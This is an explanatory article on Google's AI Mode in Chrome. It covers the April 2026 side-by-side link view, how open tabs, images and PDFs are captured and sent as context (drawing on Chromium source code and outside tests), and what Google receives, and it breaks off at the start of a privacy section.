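# Google AI Mode in Chrome: web pages beside the chat, and open tabs as context

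## What is AI Mode in Chrome, and what changed in April 2026?

AI Mode is the conversational interface of Google Search. A person asks a question by text, voice or image, gets a written answer with links to web pages, and can then ask follow-up questions. AI Mode in Chrome is the same service built into Google's web browser, where it can also use pages the person has open. On 16 April 2026, Google changed the browser version in two main ways. On desktop, clicking a link in an answer now opens the page next to the conversation. On desktop and mobile, people can now add open tabs, images and files such as PDFs to a question.

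Two other Google products are easy to mistake for AI Mode in Chrome. An AI Overview is the AI-written summary at the top of an ordinary Google results page and appears without the user choosing it. Gemini in Chrome is a separate browser assistant with its own button, though it can also read tabs.

### How AI Mode answers a question

AI Mode uses a technique Google calls "query fan-out". The system divides a question into subtopics, searches for them at the same time across several data sources, and combines the results into one response. One of Google's Gemini models plans the searches and writes the response.

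The launch post, Google's *Expanding AI Overviews and introducing AI Mode*, contains a usable example. Someone wants to know how sleep tracking differs between a smart ring, a smartwatch and a tracking mat. With ordinary search this takes several queries, and the person has to do the comparing. In AI Mode it goes roughly like this:

1. The model makes a plan. Google did not spell out the plan for this question, but a sensible one would include a search on what each device records and another on how accurate the readings are.
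2. The searches run at once. They cover the web, and can also reach the Knowledge Graph (Google's database of facts about people, places and things) and shopping data on billions of products.
3. The model adjusts the plan in light of the results. If little came back about the mat, for instance, it could search again.
4. The model writes the comparison and attaches links.

The person might then ask what happens to their heart rate during deep sleep, and the system answers in the same conversation, or thread, using the earlier questions as context. Google's launch explainer, *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), gives the example of a user who asks for a comparison of cats and dogs and then types "Which one lives longer?" The answer should still be about cats and dogs. Google warned that the system may lose the context after several follow-ups, or apply it to a question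 that the user meant to be separate.

Fan-out also affects which websites a user sees. Because AI Mode runs more searches and uses more advanced models than an AI Overview, Google expected the two to give different answers and links for the same query. When Google's systems assign low confidence to the quality of a response, AI Mode returns a list of web results instead of a prose answer. In the launch version, this was more likely for current events. Deep Search, an option for longer research, can issue hundreds of searches and produce a cited report in a few minutes, according to Google's *AI in Search*.

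The model behind AI Mode changes often. AI Mode started on a custom version of Gemini 2.0 and moved to a version of Gemini 2.5 in May 2025. By April 2026, users could switch between Gemini 3 models. *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google extended Gemini 4 Carbon, previously limited to Ultra subscribers, to Pro subscribers. Google also removed the model's name from the AI Mode header, so it no longer shows which model wrote an answer. An accuracy test of AI Mode may have used an older model, so its date is worth checking first.

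### The announcement of 16 April 2026

Robby Stein, a vice president of product at Google Search, and his colleague Mike Torres presented the change in Google's *A new way to explore the web with AI Mode in Chrome*. They wanted to fix "tab hopping," where a person starts a search in one tab, opens another to follow up an idea, and then has to go back to the first to continue.

Their main remedy, available only on desktop, is to keep the chat in view. Stein and Torres described someone shopping for a coffee maker that suits a small apartment and can make lattes. AI Mode suggests some models, the shopper opens a retailer's page next to the chat, and then asks, "How easy is this to clean?" A search engine without access to the open page couldn't determine what "this" refers to. AI Mode's answer draws on both the retailer's page and the rest of the web, so a given sentence may not come from the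 page on screen.

The other addition, on desktop and mobile, is a "+" button in the search box on Chrome's New Tab page. It opens a menu where people can add any mix of recent tabs, images and files to a question. In one of Google's examples, a student revising for a statistics exam adds tabs with class notes, lecture slides and academic papers, then asks for more examples of a difficult concept. In another, a parent with several hiking sites open asks for similar trails, suitable for children, somewhere else. The menu also gives access to image creation and to Canvas, a tool for building visual content.

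Li (2026), in *Google AI Mode getting deep Chrome integration on desktop, mobile*, adds details that Google left out. The AI Mode button on the desktop New Tab page used to open the AI Mode website, but since the update it opens a prompt box on the same page. On phones, the plus menu offers the camera, photo gallery and files, and its "Tabs" option shows the open pages in a grid to choose from.

These features launched first in the United States, with other countries to follow. Google reported that early testers liked not having to switch tabs as often, and that the side-by-side view helped them stay focused. It didn't give the number of testers or any measurements, so this is best read as a product claim.

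Press accounts differ on what happened when users clicked a link before the update. According to eWeek's *Google Chrome ‘AI Mode’ Update Adds Split-Screen Browsing* (2026), links opened in new tabs. According to TechWyse's *Google Adds Side-by-Side Browsing and Cross-Tab Search*, the destination page replaced the AI panel. Google did not explicitly describe the old behavior, but it complained only about jumping between tabs. That fits eWeek's account much better, because if the page had replaced the chat, the nuisance would have been having to use the back button. On either account, users lost sight of the conversation when they followed a link.

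### From a Labs experiment to the browser

Much of what Google announced in April 2026 had been in progress for a year. AI Mode began on 5 March 2025, according to PPC Land (2025), and Google's own explainer gives the same month. It started as an opt-in experiment in Labs, Google's program for trying out unfinished features, and Google invited Google One AI Premium subscribers first. At its I/O developer conference in May 2025, Google began releasing AI Mode to everyone in the US without a Labs sign-up. By 7 October 2025, it covered more than 200 countries and territories, according to *AI Mode is now available in more languages and locations* (Budaraju, 2025).

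AI Mode took longer to reach the browser. In *Chrome*, a September 2025 post about the browser's AI features, Google promised to add AI Mode to the address bar later that month, first in the US and in English. The address bar would also suggest searches related to the page on screen, such as a warranty question for someone looking at a mattress. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Coming To Chrome Address Bar* (2025) adds that a person could ask about the current page from the address bar, get an AI Overview, and continue in AI Mode. So people could already ask about one open page, in a limited way, well before April 2026. On phones, Google added an AI Mode button under the search bar of the New Tab page, again in the US first. Google's *AI Mode in Chrome is easier to use on iOS and Android* said the shortcut would "soon" reach 160 more countries.

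The first public sign of a deeper connection between AI Mode and Chrome came in December 2025, in Chrome Canary, an experimental version of the browser. Android Authority's *Google's working to build AI Mode right into Chrome* (2025) describes a version of AI Mode that ran at an internal browser address, chrome://contextual-tasks, instead of on a Google website. It could answer questions about open tabs, while users of the web version had to copy and paste a page's address to ask about it. Android Authority thought the practical difference was small at the time because the chat was still in a separate tab. The side-by-side view later put the chat next to the page.

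It is less clear when people with ordinary Chrome could first share several tabs with AI Mode, because Google's records conflict. Google's *Chrome 145 Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026), dated 28 January, say the feature had already rolled out in Chrome 144. Google's *Chrome 146 Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026), dated four weeks later, say it rolled out in Chrome 145. Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026), updated on 31 March, contain both statements.

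Chrome 145 seems more likely. Google twice referred to it in the past tense, while the March sentence about Chrome 144 is in the future tense and looks like a leftover from an old plan. But Google's January notes also refer to 144 in the past tense, which doesn't fit this explanation. Perhaps the release began in 144 and reached most people in 145.

In both cases the feature was on desktop computers before the April announcement. Chrome 146 then added Google Drive files as another kind of context. In April, Google introduced the side-by-side view and the plus menu on the New Tab page. It referred to an "existing plus menu within AI Mode".

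### The test that sent ordinary searches to AI Mode

A month and a half later, it briefly looked as if Google might go much further. Windows Report's *Chrome tests redirecting searches to AI Mode instead of Google Search results* (2026) described a hidden setting in Chrome Canary called "Fulfill Searchbox Queries in AI Mode". When Windows Report turned it on, searches from the address bar or the New Tab page opened an AI Mode thread instead of the usual results page.

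In September 2025, a user posted on X that AI Mode should be the default for Search, and Logan Kilpatrick of Google replied "soon :)". TechSpot reports that this drew an angry reaction. Stein then said he "wouldn't read too much into this" and that the aim was to make AI Mode easier to reach. Less than two weeks later, Google announced access to AI Mode from the address bar.

On 5 June 2026 Rajan Patel, Google's vice president of engineering for Search, issued a firmer denial than before. He called the setting an error and wrote, "We're not planning to make AI Mode the default for Chrome searches." Engadget's *Google experiments with sending Chrome searches straight to AI* (2026) includes his statement in an update.

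There is some reason to doubt that the setting was a mistake. The programmer who added it had left a note that it was "just for exploration", with no current plans for release, which suggests a deliberate trial more than a mistake. Windows Report also found the code unusually complete for a prototype, with middle-clicks and Ctrl-clicks, for example, working just as they do in normal search. Google had also called AI Overviews and AI Mode experiments before giving them to hundreds of millions of people. Still, Patel and the programmer agree that Google had no plan to launch the setting. As of October 2026, the instructions in Google's *Use AI to search & ask about your tabs* still included pressing the AI Mode button before asking, which would be unnecessary if AI Mode were the default. Patel's statement was about Google's plans in June 2026, though, and the company could change them.

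### Where each part works in December 2026

AI Mode is far more widely available than its Chrome features. Google lists the countries and languages that AI Mode supports, but it says only, in *Use AI Mode in Chrome* and on the page about tabs, that the Chrome features are "gradually coming" to people outside the US and to languages other than English.

The best-documented expansion abroad is in the UK. *AI Mode hits Chrome address bars in the UK* (Cubbins, 2026) reported on 26 August 2026 that people there could open AI Mode from the address bar, use open tabs as context and upload images. Gemini in Chrome had reached British desktop users six weeks earlier.

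| Part | Devices | Where |
|---|---|---|
| AI Mode itself | Web browsers and the Google app | Over 200 countries and territories and more than 90 languages; France and mainland China are not on Google's list |
| AI Mode button in Chrome | Desktop (New Tab page and address bar), Android and iOS | US; UK address bar since August 2026; gradual elsewhere |
| Tabs, images and files added to a question | Desktop, Android and iOS | US; tabs and images in the UK since August 2026; gradual elsewhere |
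| Web page next to the chat | Desktop only | US; gradual elsewhere, with no list of countries |

Someone in Germany or Kenya can therefore open AI Mode on the web and get the same kind of answer as an American user, but may not be able to add a tab or keep the chat open next to a page. Google cautions that even in countries with these features, not every person or device has them yet.

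## What happens when you click a link in AI Mode?

On a desktop computer, a link in an AI Mode answer opens as a normal web page, and the chat shrinks into a panel next to it. The reader can scroll the page, sign in to the site and follow its links while the chat stays open.

### One click, start to finish

Glenn Gabe, a search consultant, published a walk-through the day after the launch, in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's AI Mode Now Opens Links In Split View On Desktop* (2026). He had asked AI Mode how Major League Baseball's new challenge system, which lets players contest an umpire's ball or strike call, was going so far that season. The answer included a link to mlb.com, the league's website. From there:

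1. He clicked the link. The mlb.com page opened on the right, and AI Mode stayed on the left.
2. A notice in the chat told him that he could ask about the open tab.
3. He asked follow-up questions about the page in the chat.
4. He clicked a link on the mlb.com page itself. The next page loaded, and the chat was still there.

In the fourth step, the chat stays open even beside pages that AI Mode never recommended, for as long as the person keeps clicking. Gabe compared it to having a companion for a whole research session. He thought some users would like this and some publishers would not, because the other links in the answer stay easy to click. He also saw the visits in Google Analytics as usual, which fits with Chrome loading the real page and not a copy.

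9to5Google (2026) described the layout as a new side panel that the conversation shrinks into, and Chrome's source code supports that description. Gabe called the layout a variant of split view, Chrome's feature for showing two pages in one tab. The difference affects what happens when someone switches tabs.

### How Chrome takes over the click

Google builds Chrome from Chromium, an open-source project, so much of the mechanism is public. The relevant code is called Contextual Tasks, where a "task" is a record that connects one AI Mode thread with one or more browser tabs.

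The source file contextual_tasks_ui_service.cc (Chromium, 2025) has the most detailed account of what happens after a click. It was public by December 2025, about four months before the launch, so the current version of Chrome may differ in some details.

Chrome has to put AI Mode inside a page that the browser controls before it can move the chat into a browser panel, because a website can't move itself there. Chrome recognizes an AI Mode address by its Google domain, a path that starts with "/search" and a setting called "udm" with the value 50. When a tab is about to load such an address, Chrome cancels the load and opens chrome://contextual-tasks, the internal page that Android Authority found in Chrome Canary. Google's AI Mode page then loads in a frame inside the internal page, so the user still sees AI Mode.

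When the user clicks a link in the chat, this follows:

1. **Chrome checks the destination.** If the link leads to another AI Mode page or to a sign-in page, it opens in the chat's own frame. Links to other websites go on to the next step.
2. **Chrome cancels the original navigation.** A separate file from Chromium (2025) handles this. The cancellation comes before the browser requests the page, so the website should not receive two requests for one click.
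3. **Chrome opens the page in a new tab.** It places the tab directly after the chat's tab and brings it to the front.
4. **Chrome moves the chat.** It takes the chat out of its old tab, records that the new tab belongs to the same task, and puts the chat in the side panel.
5. **Chrome opens the panel.** The page and the chat are now next to each other.

Chrome moves the running chat instead of reloading it, so the conversation should continue where it was. The chat's old tab disappears as the new one opens, which keeps the number of tabs the same. Because the new tab starts with an empty history, the Back button in this version of the code would not return the user to the chat, but the chat is already on screen.

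The second kind of click in Gabe's test was on a link within mlb.com. Chrome doesn't interfere with ordinary links between web pages, so the next page loads in the same tab. The tab still belongs to the same task, and nothing causes the panel to close.

Clicking another link in the chat opens a new tab after the current one, because the chat is already in the panel and no longer has its own tab for the page to replace. Chrome connects the new tab to the same task. Someone who opens five sources from one answer wouldn't have to switch back to the chat each time, but would have five tabs connected to it.

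A later header file from Chromium (2025), in a copy dated January 2026, lists the program's functions and describes them in comments. One function switches to an existing tab if the clicked page is already open, which slightly reduces the number of tabs. The two addresses must be identical, so the same article with a tracking code at the end of its address would presumably open again.

### What happens when you switch or close tabs

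Another file from Chromium (2025) contains the rules for connecting tabs to tasks. A task can have many tabs, but a tab can belong to only one task at a time. If Chrome connects a tab to a new task, it first removes the old connection. The connection is only a pair of ID numbers, and Chrome does not read the page to make it. A separate process adds page content to a question.

The panel's behavior when the user switches tabs is less certain. According to comments in the January header file, one service coordinates all the side panels that show AI Mode threads, and Chrome notifies it when the user changes tabs. Chrome can also look up which task any tab belongs to. So the chat probably appears next to the tabs connected to it, and a tab connected to another thread probably brings up that thread instead.

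Switching tabs can also change what a question is about. In the interface code from Chromium (2025), the prompt box has a small label that suggests the current page as context. When the chat is in the side panel and the user moves to another tab, Chrome updates the label. If Google's coffee-maker shopper switches from one retailer's page to another's before asking about "this", the word may refer to a different machine, so it helps to check the label first.

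When someone starts a new thread in the panel, an internal setting in the 2025 code determines which of the old thread's tabs move to the new one. For example, if someone has three tabs connected to a thread about the challenge system and starts a new thread about pitchers, all three tabs move to the new thread when the setting is on. When it is off, only the tab on screen moves.

Closing a web page should not delete the conversation, because when Chrome disconnects a tab from a task, it discards the task only if no thread or other tab remains. The January header file also mentions a menu of sources in the chat. If the user picks a tab from this menu, Chrome switches to it, or reopens it if the user has closed it. A newer file, from Chromium (2026), adds functions for restoring a thread's tabs when the user opens a conversation from their history.

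### How to close the chat or give it a full tab

The 2026 file contains a command that closes the side panel and another that moves the chat to a new tab. It also refers to an expand button, which Chrome can enable or disable.

Closing the panel leaves the web page open in its tab. A toolbar button appears only after the panel closes, according to Chromium's *Don't show the contextual task ephemeral button until side panel closes*. The button presumably brings back the chat.

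When the user expands the chat, Chrome (in the 2025 code) moves it from the side panel to a new tab at the front and closes the panel. The web page stays in its own tab, so the user now has two tabs. This is close to how AI Mode worked before April 2026, except that clicking a link in the full-tab chat sends the chat back to the side panel.

People may not have an easy way to open links in the background. The 2025 function that handles clicks receives information about whether a link was going to open in a new tab, but doesn't use it for links in a chat. If Google kept this part of the design, a link that would normally open in a separate tab also opens the side-by-side view.

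### Where the released version may differ

The 2025 code was unfinished. Its default AI Mode address set the country to the United States, with a reminder to remove this once sign-in was ready. By January, the developers had added the sources menu and separate handling for ordinary Google results pages, which can appear inside the chat's frame.

The basic behavior is better supported than these details. In both 9to5Google's description of the launch and Gabe's test, the page opens, the chat moves to the side, and the chat stays there when the user follows a link on the page. The 2026 Chromium file shows that developers were still building on Contextual Tasks that year. Gabe did not test closed tabs, new threads or the expand button, so the code is the only evidence here for how those work.

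Two people with the same version of Chrome can click the same link and get different results, because Chrome checks whether Contextual Tasks is switched on and whether the user is eligible for AI Mode.

### The other sidebar, on Google Search

In October 2026, desktop users began to see another AI Mode sidebar, which is easy to confuse with Chrome's side panel but is part of Google's search pages. *Google Testing AI Mode Left Sidebar On Main Google Search Results Page* (Schwartz, 2026) reported on 14 October that Google was testing it on the left of ordinary search results. The sidebar contained a small Google logo, the chat history, a way to start an AI Mode chat and the settings icon.

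In *Google Search's new left sidebar is driving desktop Chrome users crazy*, Cubbins (2026) reported on 29 October that the sidebar was breaking page layouts and getting in the way of people who work with two windows or pages side by side. This is plausible, since a fixed-width sidebar takes up twice as large a share of a half-width window as of a full-width one.

Google went ahead anyway, and on 19 November Robby Stein announced a "collapsible sidebar" for the desktop home page worldwide, according to *Google Officially Rolls Out Collapsible Sidebar On Search* (Schwartz, 2026). Stein said it would help people return to their recent AI searches. A day later, Dent (2026) noted in *Google's latest home page redesign makes Gemini even more prominent* that Google was expanding AI in desktop search despite complaints from users and employees.

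These complaints are about Google's search pages and don't show that the side-by-side view has the same fault. But the two features do compete for the same space. A chat panel also takes width from the page next to it, and websites may change their layout in response.

### How it compares with split view and other assistants

**Split view** is the simplest alternative. It puts any two pages in one tab, and neither has to involve AI. The user chooses when to open it, whereas AI Mode's side-by-side view opens whenever the user clicks a link to a website. In Brave, another browser built on Chromium, split view is an option in the menu for a link, and a user complained in *Hide, Remove, or Move* about choosing it by accident.

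**Gemini in Chrome** looks more similar, since it is also a chat in a side panel. But people typically start with a search in AI Mode and then open a page, whereas they use Gemini in Chrome by clicking "Ask Gemini" for help with a page they already have open.

Gemini in Chrome also shares more by default than AI Mode does. Once the user has opted in, opening the assistant shares the current tab, according to Google's help page. Tabs that the user opens from the chat or from a shared page are shared too. The user can add up to 10 open tabs, and a glowing underline marks each tab that Gemini is using. Users can turn off default sharing of the current tab in Chrome's settings. In AI Mode's code, by comparison, opening a link connects the new tab to the thread and suggests it as context.

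The other large difference is that Gemini in Chrome can carry out multi-step tasks on websites, using the "auto browse" feature introduced in Google's *The new era of browsing*. Users can turn this permission off. Google's April announcement of the side-by-side view covered questions and answers about pages but did not mention AI Mode clicking or filling in forms on them.

The two panels may also behave differently across tabs. Chromium's *Activate Glic side panel on tab activation* (Glic is Google's internal name for Gemini in Chrome) describes a change that activates a tab's own Gemini chat when the user switches to that tab. Gemini's chat can also float in a window separate from the browser's side panel, and the user can later dock it to its original tab.

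| Feature | Where a clicked link opens | Is the current page shared by default? | Can the assistant act on pages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Mode, side-by-side view | In a tab next to the chat | Chrome suggests it as context | Not announced at the April 2026 launch |
| Gemini in Chrome | In a tab that is also shared with Gemini | Yes, after opting in; users can change this | Yes, if the user allows it |
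| Chrome's split view | In the other half of the tab, if the user chooses this | No assistant | No assistant |

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, now competes inside Chrome too. In July, Pal (2026) reported in *ChatGPT is coming for one of Google's smartest Chrome features* that OpenAI's new Chrome extension could summarize and explain web pages and automate tasks. These features make it a closer rival to Gemini in Chrome than to AI Mode, and Pal also compares it with Gemini's side panel.

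Other companies have built AI assistants into their own browsers. OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, both launched in 2025, put a chat next to the page and could carry out some tasks on websites. Microsoft added similar abilities to Edge through Copilot. These products change quickly, so their designs may be different by now.

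## How do open tabs, images and PDFs become part of a question?

The user picks tabs, images or files from a "+" menu, and Chrome sends Google a copy of each for the model to read with the question. For a web page, the copy is a description of the page's text and layout plus a screenshot. For a PDF, it includes the file itself.

### Adding material from the plus menu

On a desktop computer, the plus menu appears in three places. One is the New Tab page, where the user selects AI Mode at the right of the search box or presses Tab + Enter, then opens the menu at the left. According to Google, the menu offers tabs, images, files, tools and a choice of model.

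The address bar has had a plus menu since Chrome 145. The menu lists recent tabs first, followed by images, files, tools and models (Li, 2026, *Google brings full AI Mode prompt box to Chrome address bar*). When the user picks something, the address bar expands into a prompt box.

In the chat, the menu below the "Ask anything" box lists the tabs open in the current window, and "Show more" brings up others. On AI Mode's own website, people can also drag or paste a file into the box, according to Google.

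A question can combine tabs, images and PDFs. Someone replacing a coffee maker could add two retailers' pages from the list of tabs, a photo of the space on their counter, and a PDF manual for the old machine, then ask which new model would fit and be easier to clean. They can remove an item from the box before sending. Later, the sources menu in the side panel, titled "Shared tabs and files", shows what they have shared in the thread so far.

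### Limits on number, size and file type

Google's help pages for AI Mode don't state how many items a question can include or how large a file can be. The available figures come from Chrome's on-screen messages, its source code and tests by journalists.

Users can add up to 10 tabs, according to an error message in Chromium's published interface text for the AI Mode panel ("Add up to 10 tabs"). It is unclear whether images and files count toward this limit. Older default settings for the address bar allowed one file per question and suggested five tabs (Chromium, 2025). Google can change these defaults remotely, so two people with the same version of Chrome may have different limits.

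The limit for images is also 10, at least in Google's phone app. Gangwar and AssembleDebug (2026) reported in *Google's AI Mode now lets you attach up to 10 photos at once* on 25 November that the AI Mode camera now has a plus button in place of the shutter. Each tap takes another photo, and "Add photos" attaches them all, so people no longer have to reopen the camera for each one. On 27 November, Schwartz (2026) said in *Google AI Mode Supports Multiple Image Uploads* that the feature seemed to work on his iPhone.

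Neither report covers Chrome on a computer. In a January 2026 copy of the code for the chat's prompt box (Chromium, 2025), the file picker handles one file at a time, so a user would have to open it five times to add five images.

Chrome also shrinks large images. The late-2025 defaults limit width and height to 1600 pixels each, which would reduce a 4000-by-3000-pixel phone photo to 1600 by 1200. Small print may become unreadable, so a close-up of a label is safer than a photo of the whole box.

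The same defaults allow PDFs of up to 200 MB. This limit isn't fixed either, since Chromium (2025) defines the number, size and types of files as adjustable settings and includes a switch for turning PDF uploads off. Google's *Upload & analyze files in Gemini Apps* lists different limits for the separate Gemini app, with up to 10 files per prompt and 100 MB for most files.

Images and PDFs are the most reliable file types to attach. In July 2025, Google said in *New ways to learn and explore with AI Mode in Search* that it would support more types "in the months ahead", including files from Google Drive. Some other formats have at least reached testing. In *Chrome AI Mode tests support for more file types, not just PDFs*, Venkat attached Word documents, spreadsheet data (.csv), plain text and a Windows installer in Chrome Canary. AI Mode gave clear answers about the text and .csv files, handled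 Word documents at a basic level, and gave only general information about the installer. Chrome reads such files without running them.

AI Mode may not be able to use every file that the file picker lets you select. The January code already had an "All files" option, but the session code from Chromium (2025) could process only images and PDFs. Saving a Word document as a PDF first avoids the problem.

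On phones, adding a file still takes several steps. *Google's testing a faster way to share your files with AI Mode* (Rao and AssembleDebug, 2026) describes unfinished code in the Google app for Android that would let people send a file to AI Mode from another app's share menu.

### What Chrome does before it sends the question

When Google's coffee-maker shopper asks "How easy is this to clean?", the model needs the retailer's page along with the words. Chrome therefore holds the question back until it has dealt with the page:

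1. **Chrome makes sure the thread has a session.** A session is a temporary record of what the user has added. Chrome also has to check that the browser's settings allow sharing before it can add anything to the session.
2. **Chrome captures the page.** It notes which tab is on screen when the user submits the question, so switching tabs a moment later shouldn't change the subject.
3. **Chrome uploads the capture.** It skips this step if it has already uploaded a copy that is still current.
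4. **Chrome sends the question.** The message contains the user's words and a token, or ID code, for each uploaded item. The tokens connect the question to the uploads.

Chromium's code change *Upload tab context before sending Lens side panel queries* makes Chrome upload the page before sending a question asked through Lens, Google's visual search tool. If there is no session, Chrome creates one and stores the request while it captures and uploads the page. The January code for typed questions also captures and uploads before sending. If several tabs need updating, Chrome waits until it has dealt with all of them.

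In the January code, Chrome sends the question whether or not the upload worked. A comment in Chromium's session code also describes items that Chrome has uploaded and submitted before receiving confirmation that they are available on the server. The model can therefore answer a question without ever having received the page.

Chrome waits until the user submits the question to capture a tab that it added automatically, so that the copy is as recent as possible. It starts uploading a file soon after the user picks it, possibly before they have typed anything. It probably also starts uploading tabs soon after the user picks them from the menu, because the code delays only automatically added tabs. If the user removes an item before sending the question, Chrome takes the item's token out, but the upload may already have begun.

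Web pages can change during a conversation, so Chrome checks the tab on screen again when the user asks a follow-up question. In the January code, Chrome uploads a new copy if the size of the page content has changed by at least 1% or if the new screenshot differs at all.

This check can miss small changes. If a retailer cuts a price from $109 to $99, the page content becomes one character shorter, a change of far less than 1%. Chrome still uploads the page again if the price is on screen, because the screenshots differ. But if the price is further down and nothing on screen has changed, the model keeps the old price. Scrolling to the price before asking should fix this.

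Background tabs are more likely to be out of date, because the January code rechecks only the tab on screen. The code has a programmer's note about supporting several tabs later. Someone comparing prices at two stores may want to open each tab again, or add it again, before asking.

### What a capture contains

Chrome has several ways to turn a page into material for an AI model. Dan Petrovic, of the search marketing agency Dejan, described them in July 2026 in Dejan's *Google Uses Chrome to Supply Context to Gemini Chat*. AI Mode doesn't need all of them. The file that captures tabs for it, in a late-2025 copy from Chromium (2025), requests these:

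| Form | What it contains | Does the AI Mode capture code request it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The words on the page, without structure | No |
| Cleaned-up HTML | The page's code without scripts and styling | No |
| Annotated page content | Text, tables, links and other elements, with their positions | Yes, for web pages |
| Screenshot | The part of the page on screen | Yes, for web pages and PDFs |
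| PDF data | The whole file and the number of the page on screen | Yes, for PDFs open in a tab |

Chrome adds the page's address and title in each case. Given the current PDF page number, the model could presumably tell which table someone means by "this table" in a 200-page report.

Chrome also checks a web page's address and metadata to decide whether it may share the page. If it may not, the capture contains no page content. Chrome's on-screen text includes the message "This tab can't be shared" for such tabs. The rules for this check are in a separate software library.

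If Chrome couldn't read a PDF in a tab, for example because it was too large, the 2025 code continued with an empty capture. A programmer noted that an error message still had to be added, so users of that version may have had no warning.

### How Chrome describes a page

Annotated page content is the most important part of a web page's capture because it covers the whole page, while the screenshot shows only what is on screen. Chrome builds it as a tree of parts called nodes. The page is at the root, large parts such as tables branch off from it, and smaller parts such as rows and cells branch off from those.

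Chromium's *Annotated Page Content (APC)* explains that Chrome starts from the layout tree, its internal record of what it has drawn. The tree leaves out parts of a web page's code that never appear, such as menus for other screen sizes. It includes text further down the page, even if the user hasn't scrolled to it. But if a site loads its reviews only when the user scrolls down, the reviews won't be in the tree until then.

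Petrovic lists 21 types of node, including headings, paragraphs, links, images, tables, table cells and form fields. Chrome gives every node an ID number and records details such as these:

- **Position.** A box, measured in pixels, shows where the element is. Chrome records the full box and the part that is visible. Software can use the boxes to match an element to its place in a screenshot.
- **Text style.** Chrome notes color, emphasis and size. It sorts sizes into five groups from XS to XL, so a heading twice as large as normal text is XL.
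- **Labels and roles.** A button that shows only a magnifying glass may have a hidden label, "Search", written for people who use screen readers. Chrome can include this label, and it also marks areas such as the header, the main content and the footer.
- **Interaction.** Chrome records whether an element can be clicked or edited. An assistant that fills in forms needs this, but it is less useful for answering questions.

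For images, the tree contains the caption or text description and the image's address, but not the picture itself. If a store shows a price only inside a banner image, the model may have to read it from the screenshot, which requires the banner to be on screen.

Chrome leaves scripts out of the tree because users don't see them. Chromium's description also lists audio, video, canvas drawings and SVG graphics as missing, but Petrovic's list, which is probably based on newer code, has node types for all of these except audio. A video node indicates only that the page contains a video, not that Chrome sends it.

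The two accounts also differ on passwords. According to Chromium, Chrome omits a password field's value unless the user has made it visible on the page. Petrovic writes that Chrome never includes the value, even after the field changes to plain text, which is how many "show password" buttons work. Even if he is right, a visible password could still appear in the screenshot, so it is sensible to hide it before asking a question.

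Another gap is the content of frames from other websites. A frame is a page embedded in another page, such as a map or a payment form. The AI Mode code requests only frames from the same website, and Petrovic found that Chrome replaces the content of other frames with a note of where they come from. If a store embeds reviews from an outside company, the model would not get their text, although a few might appear in the screenshot.

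### A product page as a tree and as text

The following invented page is much simpler than a real one. It has a heading, a table with two prices, and a link to a cleaning guide. With Petrovic's node types, the tree would look roughly like this:

```
1 Root
  2 Heading
    3 Text: Brio 2 coffee maker
  4 Table
    5 TableRow
      6 TableCell
        7 Text: Color
      8 TableCell
        9 Text: Price
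    10 TableRow
      11 TableCell
        12 Text: Black
      13 TableCell
        14 Text: $89
    15 TableRow
      16 TableCell
        17 Text: Steel
      18 TableCell
        19 Text: $109
  20 Anchor: /cleaning
    21 Text: Cleaning guide
```

Each node also has the details described above. For example, node 19 might have normal text size, no emphasis, and a box 60 pixels wide and 24 pixels high.

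Software can then turn the tree into Markdown, a simple text format that marks headings with "#" and separates table cells with vertical bars. The numbers in braces refer back to the nodes:

```
# {#3} Brio 2 coffee maker

| {#7} Color | {#9} Price |
| {#12} Black | {#14} $89 |
| {#17} Steel | {#19} $109 |

{#21} [Cleaning guide](/cleaning)
```

If the shopper asks what the steel version costs, the model can find "Steel" and read the price in the same row. In plain text, the same table would be "Color Price Black $89 Steel $109". That is easy enough to follow with two columns, but it would be much harder with ten columns and some empty cells.

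The text includes all the words in the tree, although it has only 8 numbered pieces and the tree has 21 nodes. The other 13 nodes are the root, the heading, the link and the parts of the table, which the Markdown expresses through its layout.

### Petrovic's test of what reaches the model

Petrovic tested how much of the tree reaches Google's model. Chrome extracted 471 nodes from his agency's home page. When he then shared the tab with Gemini and asked it to show what it had received, it returned Markdown with numbered pieces, much like the example above. The Markdown contained 198 of the nodes, or 42%.

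According to Petrovic, the 198 were the parts a model can read or interact with, such as text, links, buttons and table cells, and the rest were containers used for layout. The count therefore doesn't mean that Google withheld more than half of the page. The share included is similar in the invented page, at 8 of 21.

The numbers in Petrovic's sample support this explanation, at least for tables. Going down the page, they fall by two from one cell to the next and by three from the end of one row to the start of the next. In the example, the numbers rise by the same amounts, and the skipped ones belong to cells and rows. But Petrovic wrote in a comment under the article that Google's servers filter out some nodes by criteria he had not worked out, so containers may not explain all the skipped numbers.

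Petrovic also found that Gemini received pages as he saw them when logged in. On one page, this included an "Edit page" button hidden from ordinary visitors, and he got a similar result with an online banking page. For a YouTube video, Gemini reported receiving a title, a description and a transcript in timed pieces of about eight seconds. Chrome's description of a page wouldn't normally contain a full transcript, so Google probably adds it on its servers. Li reported that people can also ask AI Mode about an open YouTube video, which may work the same way.

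The weakest part of the test is that Petrovic relied on Gemini to describe its own input. Language models can invent parts of such descriptions or leave things out. Petrovic says the numbers match the IDs from the extraction, which a model could hardly guess, so they are fairly good evidence that Gemini received the 198 pieces. The other 273 are less certain. Gemini may never have received them, or may have skipped some when it wrote out the list.

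He also tested Gemini, not AI Mode, though his article is a little confusing on this point because it says the session remains in the user's AI Mode history. Both products may well process pages the same way, because the AI Mode code requests the same kind of page description from Chrome. But that code uploads the tree without first converting it to Markdown. If AI Mode's model reads Markdown, the conversion must happen on Google's servers, so it can't be confirmed from the public code.

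The same uncertainty applies to long pages and to questions with many tabs. Chrome has a tool that divides a page into passages of similar size, and Google could use something like it to give the model only the passages that seem relevant. The AI Mode capture code doesn't do this, so Chrome uploads the whole description, but Google's servers may still select passages from it.

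## What does Google receive and keep, and how can sharing be limited?

Google receives the content and web address of every page a user shares with AI Mode. Google says it doesn't save its copies of the pages after the session, but it keeps their titles and addresses for months. It also normally saves the questions and answers, which can repeat sensitive details from a page.

### When a page leaves the computer

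In *Chrome Now Warns Users When AI Mode Shares Tab Content With Google*, Venkat describes a notice he found in Chrome Canary that included the sentence "When tabs are shared, their contents and URLs are sent to Google." He saw it after selecting part of a web page with Google Lens. The results opened in the AI Mode side panel, and the whole tab became context for further questions. Someone who selects a lamp in a photo could therefore go on to share the rest of the page.

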